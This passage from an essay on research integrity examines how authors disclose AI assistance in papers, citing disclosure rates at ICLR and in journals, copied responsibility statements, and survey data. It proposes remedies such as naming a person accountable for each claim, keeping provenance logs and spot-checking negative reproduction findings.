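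Those rates are higher than elsewhere. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, but only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed any use of AI. According to Mirończuk, the rate in their later figures rose to 0.43% in early 2025. The ICLR papers came later and from a field that uses AI heavily, and ICLR told authors that it could reject papers for breaking its rule. Neither study measures compliance directly, because nobody knows how many papers without a disclosure involved AI.

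The disclosures also contain little about code. At ICLR, 96.5% of them mentioned editing the text, but only 16.1% mentioned creating or editing code, which is about one in ten of all submissions. More than a tenth of machine-learning researchers very likely had AI help with code by then, so many probably didn't disclose it.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it was to disclose various uses of AI. Using it to create or edit code averaged 2.96, close to the middle. Across all tasks, ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when a person supervised it closely. Readers would therefore care more about disclosure for a baseline that an agent wrote alone than for one the researcher had checked line by line.

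Of those surveyed, 71% expected a disclosure to include a statement that the authors take responsibility. Only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP ones included one. The rule binds authors whether or not they include the statement, and its presence does not prove that they checked anything. The researchers found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. In it, the authors accept full responsibility for the content and say that a language model had no part in the research ideas or experimental design. This may have been true of some of those papers, but people who copy a declaration have not necessarily thought about whether it applies to them.

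Some researchers may not disclose their use of AI because disclosure can hurt them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a controlled experiment in which manuscripts were rated lower in quality when AI assistance was disclosed, especially if the AI had generated content. It also examines policy documents from ten publishers and conferences, and argues that they require authors to disclose AI use but rarely include guidance for reviewers on judging those disclosures fairly. Mirończuk describes another experiment, in which 402 American lay people trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a doctoral student. The participants did not know whether anyone had checked the work, so a disclosure that describes the checks might do less damage.

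ICLR's newer policy includes a template almost identical to one Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed. In it, authors list the tasks they used AI for, describe how they reviewed the work and accept responsibility for it. This should make disclosures more informative, though authors can copy a detailed template as easily as a vague one. JOSS gives authors a stronger incentive to disclose accurately by treating an incomplete or inaccurate disclosure as an ethical violation, with penalties that range from rejection to informing the author's institution.

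### Remedies that go beyond disclosure

Disclosing that an agent wrote the leaf baseline would not have revealed the bug. *Beyond AI disclosure* (Tursunbayeva, 2026) argues that rules should apply to claims instead of tools, and that each claim needs a named person who can reconstruct the reasoning behind it and defend it. Mirończuk sets a similar standard and suggests that researchers ask themselves about code, "Can I explain the procedure?"

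Naming one person would also divide the work between co-authors more fairly than ACM's blanket rule. All of them could remain responsible for correcting the article, while only the person named for the baseline would have to be able to explain the baseline. Senior authors might give that role to the most junior one, so the named person needs enough time to check the claim and the authority to keep it out of the article. Mirończuk suggests that live questioning without a model's help could show whether someone understands a claim, but he acknowledges that nobody has tested his proposals.

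Provenance records help after someone has noticed a problem. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a general co-chair of the RecSys 2027 conference on recommender systems, predicts that "we used AI" will soon be as uninformative as "we used software". The post calls instead for detailed logs of the research, including code changes, settings tried, failed runs and discarded results. Its author, who promotes the automation of research, takes full responsibility for the post and discloses that an AI wrote most of it.

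The leaf group could use such a log to find the missing brightness step quickly. The log would be less useful for preventing such errors, because someone has to read it and an agent's log can be longer than its code. Farrag and Saber also describe a gap in the records that coding platforms keep. A useful record would show that a person approved the agent's work and which tests they ran first.

Nobody can carefully review everything that agents produce, so reviewers should concentrate on the code that could do the most damage. Edmunds suggests keeping less reliable AI-written code for personal or low-stakes projects. Within a single article, reviewers can judge the stakes by asking what would change if a piece of code were wrong. A bug in a plotting script might misplace a label, while a bug in the main baseline can reverse the conclusion. Baselines also need attention because people have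 often neglected them. According to the RecSys co-chair's post, 63.6% of surveyed papers that used LensKit, a software library for recommender systems, did not tune their settings or did not report doing so. An agent could improve on that record if someone checked its work.

The same approach would be practical for public challenges. The ICML challenge produced 6,816 logbooks, and about 510 papers had at least one falsified or contested claim. If each check took an hour, checking every logbook would take 6,816 hours, but checking one negative finding for each of those papers would take only about 510, or about 25 minutes for each of the 1,221 participants. This would still let false successes through, but it would protect authors from mistaken reports of failure, which are more damaging.

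A right of reply would bring in the people who know the method best. NeurIPS already notifies people it suspects of plagiarism or collusion and considers their response before its programme chairs make a final decision. A challenge could similarly send the leaf group the code and the result, allow two or three weeks for an answer, and until then describe the outcome as "not reproduced in one run". The researcher with the faulty baseline could simply email the leaf group to ask why its method scored only 87%.

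Authors also have an interest in defending their papers, so the right to reply should not include a veto. If the leaf group disputes a finding, the website can show both sides until someone independent has checked the code. The organisers should not treat the group's silence as agreement. Nearly half of Raff's requests went unanswered, and people who have left research may never see the message.
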